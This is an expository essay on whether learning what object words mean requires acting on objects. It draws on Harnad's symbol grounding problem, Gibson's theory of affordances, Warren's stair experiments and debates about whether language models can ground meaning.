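# Affordances and grounded meaning: whether an agent must act on objects to learn what words for them mean

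## The question and the background it needs

A word is grounded when something other than more words connects it to the thing in the world it is about. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers have long disagreed about what grounding requires. One view is that it comes mainly from action. A learner comes to know what "cup" or "heavy" means by picking things up, tipping them, dropping them and finding out what happens. The psychologist J. J. Gibson used the term "affordance" for what an object lets a given body do, and on this view the meaning of many everyday words depends on affordances the learner has tried out. If so, a system that has only read about cups, or only seen them, does not fully know what "cup" means.

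Suppose four people have never come across a cup. The reader has books, and the viewer has pictures and films. The visitor may walk through a kitchen, crouch, and look at the shelf from any side, but may not touch anything. The handler may do what she likes with the crockery.

The reader can learn a lot from books, including that people drink tea from cups, that cups come with saucers and that they break on stone floors. The viewer learns what cups and pouring look like. The visitor can choose her viewpoint, so she can look down into the cup and find it hollow, or walk round to see whether there is a handle at the back. The handler can also learn what comes with contact, which is a good deal. According to *Haptic Exploratory Behavior During Object Discrimination*, grasping and lifting an object is enough to give a rough estimate of most of its properties. Other movements reveal particular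 properties. *Idiosyncratic selection of active touch for shape perception* recounts the psychologists Lederman and Klatzky's finding that people press on an object to judge its hardness, rub it sideways for texture and follow its outline for shape. *Visuo-Haptic Exploration for Multimodal Memory* adds that handling an object also reveals its weight and the force it takes to manipulate it. The handler can also tilt a full cup a little further each time until it spills.

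Most of the dispute is about whether any of this belongs to the meaning of "cup" or is simply more information about cups.

The visitor engages in navigation, which changes an agent's own position or view but leaves objects as they were. The handler engages in interaction, which changes the state of an object. The viewer is limited to passive observation, because someone else chose the actions that produced her films. The machine counterpart of the visitor and the handler is an embodied agent, a robot or simulated character that perceives its surroundings from a position in them and can act there. The reader's counterpart is a language model, a neural network that learns to predict text.

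### The symbol grounding problem

The reader in this example already speaks a language, and she learned "hot", "drink" and "break" in some other way. Otherwise she would face what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains one unknown string of characters with other unknown strings, so the learner never finds out what any of them means. Harnad considers the task difficult for someone who already has a first language, though codebreakers manage something close to it by drawing on their own language and their knowledge of the world. He thinks it impossible for someone learning Chinese as a *first* language, and in a footnote he extends this claim from the dictionary to the whole of Chinese literature.

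He was arguing against the theory that the mind is a symbol system, a device that manipulates tokens by explicit rules based only on the tokens' shapes. People can interpret the device's output, but the meaning then comes from them, just as the meaning of a book comes from its readers.

Harnad proposes to escape this circle of definitions by grounding some names in the senses. In his account, seeing a horse leaves an internal copy of the retinal image, which is enough for judging whether two horses look alike. Learning, with feedback about the right name, then reduces such copies to the features that reliably distinguish horses from things they might be confused with, and the name "horse" attaches to those features. Once a few names are grounded this way, others can be defined by combining them. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes,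 can identify a zebra the first time she sees one.

Harnad's scheme involves very little action. In another footnote he sets motor skills aside, though he calls Gibson's affordances relevant and says sensorimotor grounding will no doubt be as important as the sensory kind. The scheme he works out needs only sight and someone to supply names, so the viewer would meet its requirements if her films had a narrator. Even if we accept the whole dictionary argument, it counts only against the reader, and excluding the viewer or the visitor takes a further argument.

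Not every word has to be grounded directly. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) assumes that anyone who consults a dictionary already knows some of the words in it, and examines how many they must know before they can learn the rest from definitions. Someone who thinks that learning meaning requires action can therefore limit the claim to words such as "cup", "heavy" and "push", and accept that "mortgage" can be learned from a dictionary.

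Language models let people test the case that Harnad considered impossible. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, explain that a model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. The model estimates how probable each possible next token is, and training adjusts its parameters to make the token that actually follows more probable in that context. Tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. In their view, replacing symbols with vectors does not solve Harnad's puzzle, because numbers related only to other numbers are no more connected to cups than characters related only to other characters. But they think some language models can solve it, for reasons that depend on what one means by meaning.

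### What "meaning" may refer to

Whether the reader knows what "cup" means depends on how we test her. She may well struggle to pick out the cups on a table full of bowls, jugs and vases. But she can make inferences, such as concluding that there is no tea in the cup when told that it is upside down. A third test is whether she can use the word successfully with other people, for example by asking for a cup when she wants one and bringing the right object when somebody else asks.

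Quigley and Maynard (2025), in *A framework for auditing grounding claims*, make much the same distinctions. They separate extensional meaning (which objects a word applies to), inferential meaning and social-normative meaning. They note that a system can do well on tests of reference to objects and still fail tests of inference or social use. The reader shows the opposite pattern. They also warn against reading too much into one success. A robot that obeys the instruction "Pick up the red mug" may have met that combination of words before, or may be relying on an incidental cue. In their toy gridworld, an agent interpreted single words accurately but failed on a combination they had withheld.

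"Picking out the right things" can mean recognising them or referring to them. Recognising a cup is a skill that people have without being able to put it into words. Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, reports that his university students cannot say what "red" means, though any sighted child can find the red things in a room. Reference is a relation between a word and what the word is about, and a speaker can have it without being able to recognise the thing. According to the philosopher David Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, a being with no senses beyond linguistic input could come to think about Obama by receiving sentences about him, because the name reaches it through a community of speakers whose use of the name goes back to him. The same would go for "water", and presumably for "cup".

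Coelho Mollo and Millière treat reference as the central question and conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Tying the word "cup" to a stored image or grasping movement links one internal representation to another, but does not explain what makes either of them about cups. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that a camera and an arm are enough to settle the question of reference. It has less force against the claim that the reader cannot tell a cup from a vase, or cannot predict what a cup will do when someone knocks it, and these abilities are the easiest to test by experiment.

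### The five world scopes

The best-known attempt to rank the reader, the viewer and the rest comes from researchers in language technology. Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Grounds Language*, sort the experience open to a learner into five "world scopes":

1. a corpus, meaning a limited and usually curated collection of text;
2. the internet, and at the limit everything that people have ever written;
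3. perception, which brings in sight, sound and touch;
4. embodiment, where the learner acts in its surroundings;
5. the social world, where what the learner says has effects on other people.

They attach slogans to the steps. You can't learn language from the radio, they say, nor from a television, nor by yourself.

"Experience Grounds Language" addresses action in its slogan that language can't be learned from a television. It gives the example "Would a ceramic or paper plate make a better frisbee?" and argues that a system with endless hours of video would probably fail this question, because it has never thrown things and seen how speed and shape produce lift, and can't intervene to test a new hypothesis. The paper also asks whether an orange is more like a baseball or more like a banana. A system trained on a small corpus could learn little more than that the words are common nouns for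 things one can hold. Text from the internet may add that oranges and baseballs both roll. Video may show that these things give under pressure, but not how much force that takes. A learner that acts can see why both answers are good. An orange and a baseball have similar weight and texture, so they can be handled in similar ways, while an orange and a banana both have a peel, squash easily and are good to eat.

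These are illustrations, and the prediction about the plates was a guess. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar guess, that a text-only system would fail when asked how to build a coconut catapult, but Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that language models often give plausible replies to questions of that sort. People write about catapults and plates, so a right answer to one such question settles little. A better test would use objects that nobody has described.

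Another weakness of the scheme for this question is that it groups the visitor with the handler, although only the handler could throw a plate. Bisk and colleagues put mazes, simulated houses and real robots all in the fourth scope, and list following directions through a building alongside completing household tasks. Their entry condition is strict. A learner has not reached the fourth scope if one can list all its possible actions and their consequences, which rules out many simulators. But that condition concerns how open-ended the actions are, not whether they change the state of any object.

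### How strong is the claim?

People who say that action matters for meaning may be claiming that it speeds up learning, that learning is impossible without it, or that it is part of the meaning itself. Action could be the fastest way to learn a word's meaning, or even the only way, without being part of that meaning, so each claim needs its own kind of evidence.

Comparing learners who differ only in whether they act is enough to show that action speeds learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* entry cites an experiment by Martin and Schwartz in which children were better at working out a quarter of eight when they could move pie pieces than when they could only look at them. The task was arithmetic, though, so the result doesn't show that action helps children learn words.

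In *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds*, Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a model on triples made up of a picture, a sentence describing an action, and a picture of the outcome. Some versions were trained only to find the words for the change. Others were also trained to predict the outcome from the first picture and the sentence, or to work backwards from the outcome. The score was surprisal, measured in bits, which is lower when the model gives the correct word a higher probability. On verbs in verb-object pairs left out of training, the words-only version scored 8.53 bits, and a version that used half its training sequences for picture prediction scored 8.05. When picture prediction took up two thirds of the sequences, the advantage disappeared (8.61). The benefit was mainly for verbs that name a result, such as "open" and "fill", and was much smaller for nouns, so the result is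 less encouraging for learning a word like "cup". The model never acted, and an image generator had made the outcome pictures for this comparison. Information about the effects of actions helped, but testing whether producing those effects also helps would require a learner that can choose its actions.

The claim that learning is impossible without action is easier to refute than to support. A single learner that had never acted on anything but still passed the tests for "cup" would refute it, whereas however many passive learners fail, a better one might succeed. It also matters whether the claim covers only humans or every possible thinker. Chalmers grants that a human with no working senses from birth would very likely never come to think at all. He denies that this holds for every possible thinker, arguing that we can conceive of a senseless being doing arithmetic and that no one has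 found a good reason to call this impossible. Not everyone will trust that method, but his account of what such a being would lack is more useful here. It could not fully possess the concept "red", and arguably not "walking" or "dancing" either, and access to language would give it only the partial grasp of someone who relies on other speakers. "Cup" is an awkward case between these concepts and arithmetic, because it involves both a geometric shape and the act of drinking, which geometry doesn't capture.

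Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that an agent needs interaction but not a body, because it learns about causes from feedback on its own actions, and a program working on the internet gets such feedback too. They use "embodiment" only for presence in physical space, so a character in a simulated kitchen would not have it. They concede that physical intuition may require a body, but argue that intelligence does not require physical intuition. That may be true of intelligence in general, but for a word like "cup", physical intuition could be what is in dispute.

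The claim that action is part of a word's meaning is about what knowing the word consists in, however the person learned it. It has to allow that someone who learned "cup" in the ordinary way and then lost the use of both arms surely still knows the word. Its defenders therefore look for traces of action in the brain. Trott sets out which findings bear on this in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)*. Brain scans show activity in motor areas when people read words like "kick", but that activity might be a by-product of understanding the words. A better test is whether damage to those areas, or magnetic pulses that disturb them, changes how people process action words but not other words. If so, the motor system contributes to processing action words.

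Even that would show only a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, according to critics, embodied theories wrongly treat what merely contributes to cognition as part of it. Comparing the four learners will not decide the point either. If the viewer matched the handler on every question and every task involving cups, someone could still insist that she had missed part of the meaning, but would then have to say what difference the missing part makes.

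## What an affordance is

James J. Gibson, who spent most of his career studying vision, made up the noun "affordance" because he knew of no word that referred to an animal and its surroundings together. The term appears in his 1966 book *The Senses Considered as Perceptual Systems*. His fullest account is a chapter called *The Theory of Affordances*, published in 1977 and again in his last book, *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979). The chapter defines the affordances of an environment as what it offers an animal, "either for good or ill". For example, a knife affords cutting, but it also affords being cut if you hold it the wrong way.

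His main example is the ground. A surface supports an animal if it is roughly horizontal, roughly flat, large enough and rigid enough. A physicist could measure all four properties in ordinary units, but how large or rigid is enough depends on the animal. A pond's surface supports a water bug but not a dog. If a surface that can bear a person is also about knee-high, it affords sitting, whether it is a bench or a ledge and whatever its colour. Knee height varies from person to person, so a bench that is a seat for an adult can be an obstacle for a child. Whether an object can be grasped also depends on the body. A person can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one, because the hand has to span the distance between two opposite faces.

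An affordance depends on the animal's body but, according to Gibson, not on what the animal wants. The Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka had held that a postbox invites posting only while one has a letter to post. Gibson answered that a need may draw somebody's attention to the postbox, but the postbox affords posting whether or not the person has that need. According to *To see things is to perceive what they afford*, an article on Gibson's concept, affordances are properties of things and not of anyone's experience.

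Gibson also extended the idea to affordances that have little to do with body size. For people who write letters and live in a community with a postal system, he says, a postbox affords posting. In a country without a postal service, the same box would only afford pushing paper through a slot.

### Warren's stairs

For simpler affordances, psychologists can measure the fit between body and surroundings. William Warren did this for stairs in *Perceiving affordances* (1984), varying the height of the riser, the upright part of a step, in relation to people's leg length. He had a tall group and a short group judge which steps they could climb, and took the boundary to be the riser height at which half the answers were yes, as Lobo, Heras-Escribano and Travieso describe in *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* (2018). The boundary was higher for the tall group, but it was about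 0.88 of leg length for both groups. Leg length here means standing height minus sitting height, as OUHSC's *Climbability* explains.

Someone with 80 cm legs should therefore stop calling steps climbable at about 70 cm, and someone with 95 cm legs at about 84 cm. Only the person with longer legs can climb a 75 cm step, and each person can see whether they can climb it.

People were also roughly right about what their legs could do, since the boundary fell about where a biomechanical model of climbing predicted. Warren also measured how much energy people used on stairs with different riser heights. The height people preferred by eye was close to the one that took the least energy to climb. *Reaching conceptual stability by re-articulating empirical and theoretical work on affordances*, a review of this kind of research, lists similar experiments on which ditches people think they can cross,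 which balls they can catch and which barriers they can pass under.

Warren's subjects were adults who had been climbing stairs for most of their lives, so his results don't show how they came to see which steps they could climb. His ratio also has limits. Leg length was not enough to predict which steps older adults could manage, because their legs had become weaker and less flexible, and the model needed further terms. This raises the question of whether an affordance is relative to the body's measurements or to what the body is able to do.

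### Disposition, relation or suggestion

Gibson's followers have never agreed on a definition of affordances. *The Theory of Affordances (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 8)* (2026), a blog post on rereading the chapter, attributes the continuing arguments to affordances being "slightly weird" from a traditional point of view.

Michael Turvey, a leading follower of Gibson, proposes that affordances are dispositions, like solubility. Salt is soluble even in a dry jar because it would dissolve if someone put it in water. This depends on a property of the salt and a matching property of the water. Similarly, a crevice affords crawling into for a lizard because its width suits the lizard's. Turvey and his colleagues call the lizard's matching property an "effectivity".

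The philosopher Anthony Chemero instead defines an affordance as a relation between a feature of the surroundings and an ability of the animal. One of his reasons is that abilities, unlike dispositions, can fail. Salt always dissolves when the conditions are right, but a person who can climb stairs occasionally trips. Abilities can also change while the body's measurements stay the same, which fits the case of the older climbers. Gibson remarks that water may afford swimming, but that the swimmer must be equipped for it by nature or by learning. On Chemero's definition, a lake comes to afford swimming to a child when she learns to swim. If that is right, practice can create affordances as well as reveal them.

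Designers mostly use the word in another sense. Donald Norman brought it into their field in 1988, in the book now known as *The Design of Everyday Things*, and applied it to the actions a user can readily perceive. In a room with an armchair and a softball, a strong enough visitor could throw the chair and sit on the ball, so the room affords both actions on Gibson's definition. On Norman's, the affordances are the actions the objects suggest, such as sitting on the chair and throwing the ball. Norman later said he had not meant to narrow the term. In the 2013 edition he introduced the word "signifier" for a cue that shows people where to act, and kept "affordance" for what is possible.

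The definitions differ on unusual cases. You can open a bottle of wine by standing it in a shoe and knocking the shoe against a wall until the cork comes out, though hardly anyone who looks at a shoe sees this use. For Turvey, the shoe affords it anyway, just as salt is soluble even in a sealed jar. For Chemero, it depends on which ability we mean. Most adults can hold a shoe and knock it against a wall, but if the ability is opening bottles with shoes, people who have never learned the trick lack it. In Norman's original usage, the affordance doesn't exist until somebody notices it.

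In an example of Gibson's, a man takes a closed glass door for an open doorway and walks into it. Turvey and Chemero can agree that the closed door never afforded walking through and that the man made a mistake. In Norman's 1988 usage, the door had a perceived affordance of passage. That sounds odd, but it is useful to an architect, who needs to know what people will try to do.

It is harder to say whether a locked door affords opening. Someone who thinks in dispositions could say either that the door is still openable and merely lacks a condition, as the salt lacks water, or that the bolt has removed the disposition. Chemero could say that the door affords opening to anyone with the key, but then he has to count having a key as an ability, which stretches the meaning of "ability". The handle looks pullable whether or not the door is bolted. The least troublesome answer is probably that the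 door does not afford opening to a person without a key, since she would fail if she tried. But a locked door and an unlocked one can look exactly alike, so she may have to try the handle to find out whether the door is locked. This is awkward for Gibson's boldest claim, that we see affordances directly.

### Affordances in the light

The claim rests on what Gibson called the ambient optic array. Light reflected from the surrounding surfaces reaches any point in a room from every side, and it varies with direction because the surfaces differ. An eye at that point receives a pattern of nested angles, in which the angle a wall takes up contains the angle of a door, which contains the angle of its handle. When the observer moves, these angles change, but some relations between them stay constant. Gibson called these constant relations invariants, and he thought that perceiving consists in picking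 them up.

Simple geometry shows how this could work for stairs. On level ground the horizon is at the height of the observer's eyes. Let *E* be her eye height, *h* the height of a step and *d* its distance. Call the angle from the horizon down to the foot of the step α, and the angle from the horizon down to its top edge β. Then tan α = *E*/*d* and tan β = (*E* − *h*)/*d*, and dividing one by the other gets rid of the distance:

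*h*/*E* = 1 − tan β / tan α

Suppose her eyes are 160 cm above the ground and the step is 40 cm high. The two angles are about 21.8 and 16.7 degrees from four metres away, and about 38.7 and 31.0 degrees from two metres. Both pairs give a ratio of 0.25, so the step is a quarter of her eye height. If her legs are half as long as her eyes are high, the step is half her leg length, well below Warren's 0.88. She never needs the height of the step in centimetres, or even its distance. Gibson thought that people pick up an invariant more easily when it is on the scale of their own bodies, as this one is.

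Gibson used "directly" to mean that an observer perceives that a step is climbable without first registering its size and shape, consulting her memory of steps, and inferring that she could climb it. He thought the same of infants, and that they notice what a thing affords before they notice its colour or form. On his account, the organ of sight is a pair of eyes in a head that turns, on a body that walks around, so he did not think of the observer as a camera.

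### Does "direct" perception explain anything?

*How direct is visual perception?* (1981), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, is the best-known attack on Gibson's theory. They ask how people see that something is a shoe. One could reply that people pick up the property of being a shoe, which all shoes and only shoes have. The same reply would explain how the art expert Bernard Berenson could recognise a genuine Leonardo by looking. Since it could be given for any perceptual achievement, it explains none of them. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that Gibson's theory has no content unless he restricts what a perceiver can pick up.

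Fodor and Pylyshyn consider several ways Gibson could restrict which properties are perceived directly. The most promising allows only properties that scientific laws connect with light. Laws describe how a surface's texture affects the light coming off it, but presumably none describe how edible things or writing implements, as such, affect light. Things that share an affordance often share a colour or a shape, which laws do connect with light. But a perceiver who judges from a berry's colour that it is edible has made an inference, and Gibson said that perceiving an affordance doesn't involve one.

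Fodor and Pylyshyn also suggest finding out what vision responds to by separating light from the objects it normally comes with. People see an object when a hologram supplies the light without the object, but see nothing when the lamp is switched off and only the object remains. They conclude that the eye picks up only properties of light, and that perceivers infer everything else. Mistakes seem to support this. When a bird flies into a window, a follower of Gibson can say that it failed to pick up the information for glass. But a person might recognise the window from the same light, which Fodor and Pylyshyn explain by saying that people know a lot more about windows than birds do.

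Gibson had died in 1979, so Turvey and other followers replied for him, in the same year as Fodor and Pylyshyn's attack. They rejected the example of the shoe because "shoe" names a thing that has many affordances, not an affordance. They also thought their critics misunderstood what perception is for. Fodor and Pylyshyn treat perceiving as arriving at a belief, while for Gibson it guides activity, as when a walker adjusts her stride to the ground.

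They were more accommodating about the demand for laws, and tried to supply some. Their example was the marsh periwinkle, a snail that climbs plant stems as the tide comes in. They suggested that in the snail's habitat, anything upright and opaque that is tall enough and takes up the right width of view is something the snail can climb. If a certain pattern of light occurs only when such a surface is present, and such a surface is always climbable, then the pattern specifies by law that the surface is climbable, and the snail need not infer it. They added that inference would not help the snail much, because it can only conclude that a stem is climbable if it already has the idea of something climbable, and we would then have to explain where that idea came from.

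Their model for such an optical pattern was a quantity that the psychologist David Lee studied. An object of width *s* at distance *d* takes up an angle of roughly *s*/*d* when it is far enough away. If it approaches at a steady speed *v*, the angle grows at the rate *sv*/*d*². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives *d*/*v*, the time remaining before contact. So if the angle is growing by a tenth of its present size each second, the object will arrive in ten seconds, whatever its size, distance or speed. This is a good answer to the charge that Gibson's invariants are empty, because we can state this one exactly and test whether animals use it.

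The snail is a less convincing case. The pattern its eyes might use was an educated guess, and the law would hold only where upright opaque things are climbable, so a greased pole would be an exception. In general the reply works well where shape, size and motion determine what a body can do, as with steps and collisions. It works badly for edibility, which depends on chemistry, and for postboxes, which depend on someone collecting the letters. A cup is somewhere in between, because the light reveals its hollow shape but may not reveal whether it will survive a drop.

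Gibson's followers also argued that an animal outside the laboratory rarely has to rely on a single glimpse. It can move closer, look again or change its angle. Gibson's wife, the developmental psychologist Eleanor Gibson, thought this exploration was central to how anyone learns to perceive affordances.

### How infants learn affordances

Eleanor Gibson held that the information reaching a baby is already rich, and that the baby's task is to find the part that matters. She called this process differentiation. An older view held instead that a baby receives poor and meaningless sensations and gradually enriches them with associations, for instance by connecting the look of a cube with its feel. Lobo and colleagues connect differentiation with the reduction of uncertainty, a principle from Gibson's 1969 book on perceptual learning, in which the learner works towards the features that tell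 one possibility from another.

A baby finds affordances by exploring. She turns her head, reaches for a block, puts it in her mouth or bangs it on the floor, and each action changes what she sees, hears or feels. Some of these changes recur. Things that look a certain way turn out soft each time she squeezes them, and others make a noise each time she lets go. She learns to attend to the features that go with these outcomes and ignore the rest. What she has to learn changes as her body grows. Young babies explore mostly with their eyes and mouths. At around five months they start to reach for things, and a few months later they crawl, so floors and edges matter to them in a new way.

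Eleanor Gibson's most famous apparatus, which she built with Richard Walk, was the visual cliff, a sheet of glass extending over a drop and easily strong enough to hold a baby. James Gibson recounts that many crawling infants patted the glass but would not venture out onto it. Patting is the kind of exploration Eleanor Gibson describes, and it correctly indicated a solid surface. But the light still had the structure that goes with a sheer drop, and those babies relied on sight. So a learner who explores a surface by hand will not necessarily act on what she feels.

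### Is looking enough?

The Gibsons used "exploration" to mean much more than handling objects, so it would be a mistake to count them as supporters of the view that learners must handle things. Lobo and colleagues quote Eleanor Gibson's remark that "We don't simply see, we look", by which she meant that seeing involves moving the eyes and head. A baby who leans over to get a better view of a ball is exploring it, even though the ball doesn't move.

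James Gibson's theory of light goes further. Gibson says that the optic array specifies whether an object is of a graspable size, so nobody has to associate a felt size with a seen size before perceiving that she could grasp the object. The visitor, who may look but not touch, can see that the cup is hollow, has a flat base and is narrower than the span of her hand. If light specifies what these surfaces afford, she could perceive that the cup affords grasping, filling and standing on a table without ever having picked up a cup.

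The viewer is slightly worse off than the visitor because a film fixes the point of observation. If a 20 cm step is filmed from 25 cm above the floor, the ratio of step height to eye height is 0.8. For a standing adult with eyes at 160 cm, the same ratio would mean a step of 128 cm. The viewer would have to use other knowledge, such as the usual size of the people in the shot, to correct for the camera's height. The visitor does not need this correction, even though she has not moved any objects.

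Someone who thinks handling is necessary can still object that light may contain information a novice has not yet learned to use. Gibson grants this. He says people have to learn that an innocent-looking leaf is a nettle, and that learning to see what things really are can be very difficult. People can learn about the nettle by touching it or by being told. Gibson's claim that affordances can be perceived without much learning applies only to what he calls the basic ones.

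Light doesn't specify some affordances at all, or does so only after something happens. Gibson mentions the electric shock from a radio cabinet and acid that looks like water. The locked door is another example, as is a sealed box that may hold feathers or lead. The visitor couldn't tell whether she could lift the box by looking at it from every side. She would need to try it, watch somebody else try it, or read the label. These cases show that looking around is not enough for every affordance, but not that a learner has to handle anything before she can perceive the affordances that depend only on shape and size.

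Gibson insisted that a person need not classify or name an object to see its affordances. She can see that a stone could be a missile, a paperweight or a hammer, and once she knows what she can do with it, he said, she can call it whatever she pleases.

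## The argument from affordances to word meaning

Gibson held that a person can see what a stone is good for before she has a word for it. Other writers have since tied affordances to words, and argue that someone who doesn't know what people can do with stones doesn't fully know what "stone" means. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Knowing what a word for an object means includes knowing what such objects afford.
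2. What an object affords is a fact about what would happen if a certain body acted on it.
3. Nobody can fully learn such facts from text or from watching.
4. So a learner has to act on objects and experience the effects.

Few people make the argument in exactly this form, but an article in The Conversation by a psychologist and a doctoral student in cognitive science comes close. They argue that understanding the phrase "paper sandwich wrapper" includes knowing how the wrapper looks and feels and what it weighs, and therefore what one could do with it, such as scrunch it into a ball or cover one's hair. In their view, a language model without hands can't work out these uses and can only fake them when it has come across something similar in text. They think even a model that also had pictures would need to interact with the world. They limit their claim to "humanlike" understanding, which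 leaves room for some other kind.

Step 2 needs less defence than the other steps. It is about what *would* happen, so it can be true of a cup that nobody ever touches.

### How people make sense of a sentence

*Symbol Grounding and Meaning* (Glenberg and Robertson, 2000) offers a theory of comprehension, the indexical hypothesis, that supports step 1. One of its examples is the sentence "Jareb stood on the chair to change the light bulb."

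A person who reads this sentence first ties its phrases to things. "The chair" may refer to a chair in front of her. If there isn't one, she uses a perceptual symbol, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's term for a mental representation that keeps perceptual information, in this case about chairs. Next she derives the chair's affordances. It affords sitting to people but not to elephants, and an adult who can lift it could use it to hold off a snarling dog. Finally she combines, or "meshes", the affordances into something a body could do. The light bulb gives Jareb a reason to stand on the chair rather than sit on it, and the grammar indicates that he is on top of it, not underneath.

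Kaschak and Glenberg (2000), in *Constructing Meaning*, studied what grammar contributes to meaning by giving people new verbs made from nouns, such as "to crutch". The sentence's structure influenced the meaning people gave the verb. For instance, "she crutched him the ball" suggests a pass, but "she crutched the ball" doesn't.

Glenberg and Robertson say that biology and physics, not logic, limit meshing. A person can sit and eat at the same time but can't sit and jump. If Jareb turns out to be a pet fish, the sentence stops making sense, though it is still grammatical. They also describe a man called Erik who wades barefoot in a lake and then dries his feet with his glasses. This is nonsense until we learn that he was clowning around in a huge pair carved out of sponge. The sentence then makes sense because sponge can dry feet, even though the word "glasses" is the same.

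The examples are good evidence that people use affordances to understand sentences, but weaker evidence about what single words mean. Glenberg and Robertson conclude that "chair" has no fixed meaning, because a chair can be a seat, a step or a weapon. But "chair" could equally mean the same thing in each case, with people using what they know about chairs to work out what Jareb did.

The theory also gives only limited support to step 4. Glenberg and Robertson say that people get their knowledge of affordances from perception or from perceptual symbols, and that they easily understand uses they have never tried, such as wrapping a newspaper round one's face against the wind. A reader must also know what the chair affords Jareb, which may differ from what it affords the reader. For example, readers know that a fish can't stand on a chair, which they can't have learned by acting with a fish's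 body.

### Words as pointers to concepts

Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, make a broader case for step 1. They argue that a word points to a concept, which is part of a person's knowledge of the world, and that perception and movement connect the concept to actual things. When somebody shouts "Watch out for the car", the word activates the hearer's knowledge of what cars look like, which helps her find the car, and of where cars go, which helps her decide to jump back onto the pavement. The warning would be useless if "car" led her only to other words.

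They list five things that any account of word meaning has to explain. People describe what is in front of them ("That knife is in the wrong place"), choose words to suit what they want, follow requests, understand new combinations such as "apartment dog", and change their beliefs because of what they hear. One of their example requests, "Pick up the knife carefully", fits step 1 well because nobody could follow it properly without knowing where to hold a knife and that the blade can cut them.

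But an example they give of changing one's beliefs, "Umbrellas fail in winds over 18 knots," fits poorly with step 3. This is a fact about what umbrellas afford, and a person can learn it more exactly from the sentence than by taking an umbrella out in a gale.

Lake and Murphy leave open where word meaning stops and general knowledge begins. They mention views ranging from Jerry Fodor's, on which "dog" just means the property of being a dog, to the view that there is no boundary. They don't need to choose among these views because they are asking whether people and machines understand words in the same way. Step 1 needs an answer, because if Fodor is right, what a knife does to a hand is a fact about knives and not part of what "knife" means. The step is easier to defend as a claim about competence, namely that someone with no idea what knives can do could not use the word as other people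 do.

### Moons, mammoths and elms

Words for things that hardly anyone has touched are a difficulty for step 1, even when it is read as a claim about competence. Only twelve people have walked on the moon, and nobody alive has seen a living mammoth, but children learn both words from pictures and stories. Gibson's notion is broad enough to give the moon some affordances, since people can walk by its light and tell the time of the month from its shape. But people learn these affordances by looking at the moon, so they don't support the claim that learners must handle things.

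A better reply is that people build the meaning of "mammoth" from their experience of handling other things. A mammoth is roughly an elephant with long hair. Most people haven't handled an elephant either, but they have pulled hair and pushed against things too heavy to move. This argument has the same form as Harnad's zebra example, but it adds touch to sight.

But the word "cup" can be learned in the same way. A cup is a stiff, hollow thing, open at the top and small enough to hold in one hand, that people drink from. Someone who had handled stones, gourds and water but never a cup could learn the word from that sentence. So on this reply, most words for objects can be learned without acting on the objects themselves, and the requirement to act holds only for a small stock of words such as "heavy", "hold" and "push". That requirement would still exclude a learner who had never handled anything,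 because such a learner would have no basic words from which to learn the others.

Words for seeing are a parallel case, though they involve sensation more than action. People blind from birth use "see", "look" and "glance" in ordinary conversation. They know that sighted people can see a mountain from miles away, that a wall blocks the view, and that a glance is shorter than a stare. If knowing a word required the experience it stands for, they could not know these words. Here too, a defender of that requirement can reply that blind speakers build on experience of their own. In the 1980s the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind girl who, when told to look up, kept her head still and reached upwards with her hands. She evidently understood "look" through her own way of exploring. But she could not have learned by touch that other people see distant mountains, and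 would have had to learn it from what people said and did.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam's objection is about reference. He admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but argued that his word "elm" still referred to elms because he deferred to people in his community who could tell the difference. By the same reasoning, a speaker could refer to cups while knowing nothing about what cups afford.

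Defenders can answer that deference has to stop somewhere. If everybody relied on somebody else to identify elms, nothing would tie the word to the trees. That seems right, but it requires only that some members of the community interact with elms, and looking at the leaves might be enough. Defenders can also answer that deference doesn't make anyone competent. Putnam would be bad at finding elm wood, and someone who merely deferred to others about "knife" couldn't lay a table. This answer is stronger, but defenders who give it concede Putnam's point about reference and defend step 1 only as a claim about what speakers can do.

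### What symbols leave out

Step 3 is the claim that text and watching are not enough. Glenberg and Robertson defended the part about text against two theories of the 1990s, Latent Semantic Analysis and the Hyperspace Analogue to Language. Both represented a word's meaning as a vector computed from the contexts in which it appears in a large body of text. The second, for example, recorded which words occurred near each other within a moving ten-word window in about 300 million words of text. Glenberg and Robertson tested how well such vectors predict which sentences people find sensible. They also argued that no system of arbitrary symbols could make that judgement as people do.

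Suppose a system has to decide whether a matchbook could protect someone's face from the wind. It might deduce the answer from stored facts. Given enough of them, it will conclude that a matchbook could, because matchbooks are cardboard, recycling turns cardboard into newsprint, and a sheet of newsprint covers a face. People don't draw that conclusion. The system might instead store such a detailed code for shape that it could generate an image of the matchbook and compare it with an image of the face. But then, the argument goes, the system gets its answer from the image, and the code is no longer arbitrary because it is systematically related to shape.

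The recycling example is an unfair test, since a sheet of newsprint is no longer a matchbook and a competent reasoner would notice. The point about images also supports the other side, because it allows that a code with the right relation to shape would be enough, and the argument doesn't show that a network couldn't develop such a code from text. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that the vectors in a language model are not arbitrary in the way classical symbols are, because patterns in language have shaped them. Whether those patterns carry enough information about size, stiffness and strength is an empirical question.

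Glenberg and Robertson cite evidence that children can't learn a language by watching television alone. This doesn't show that the children fail because they can't handle the objects, since a child watching television also has no one to answer her or notice what she is looking at.

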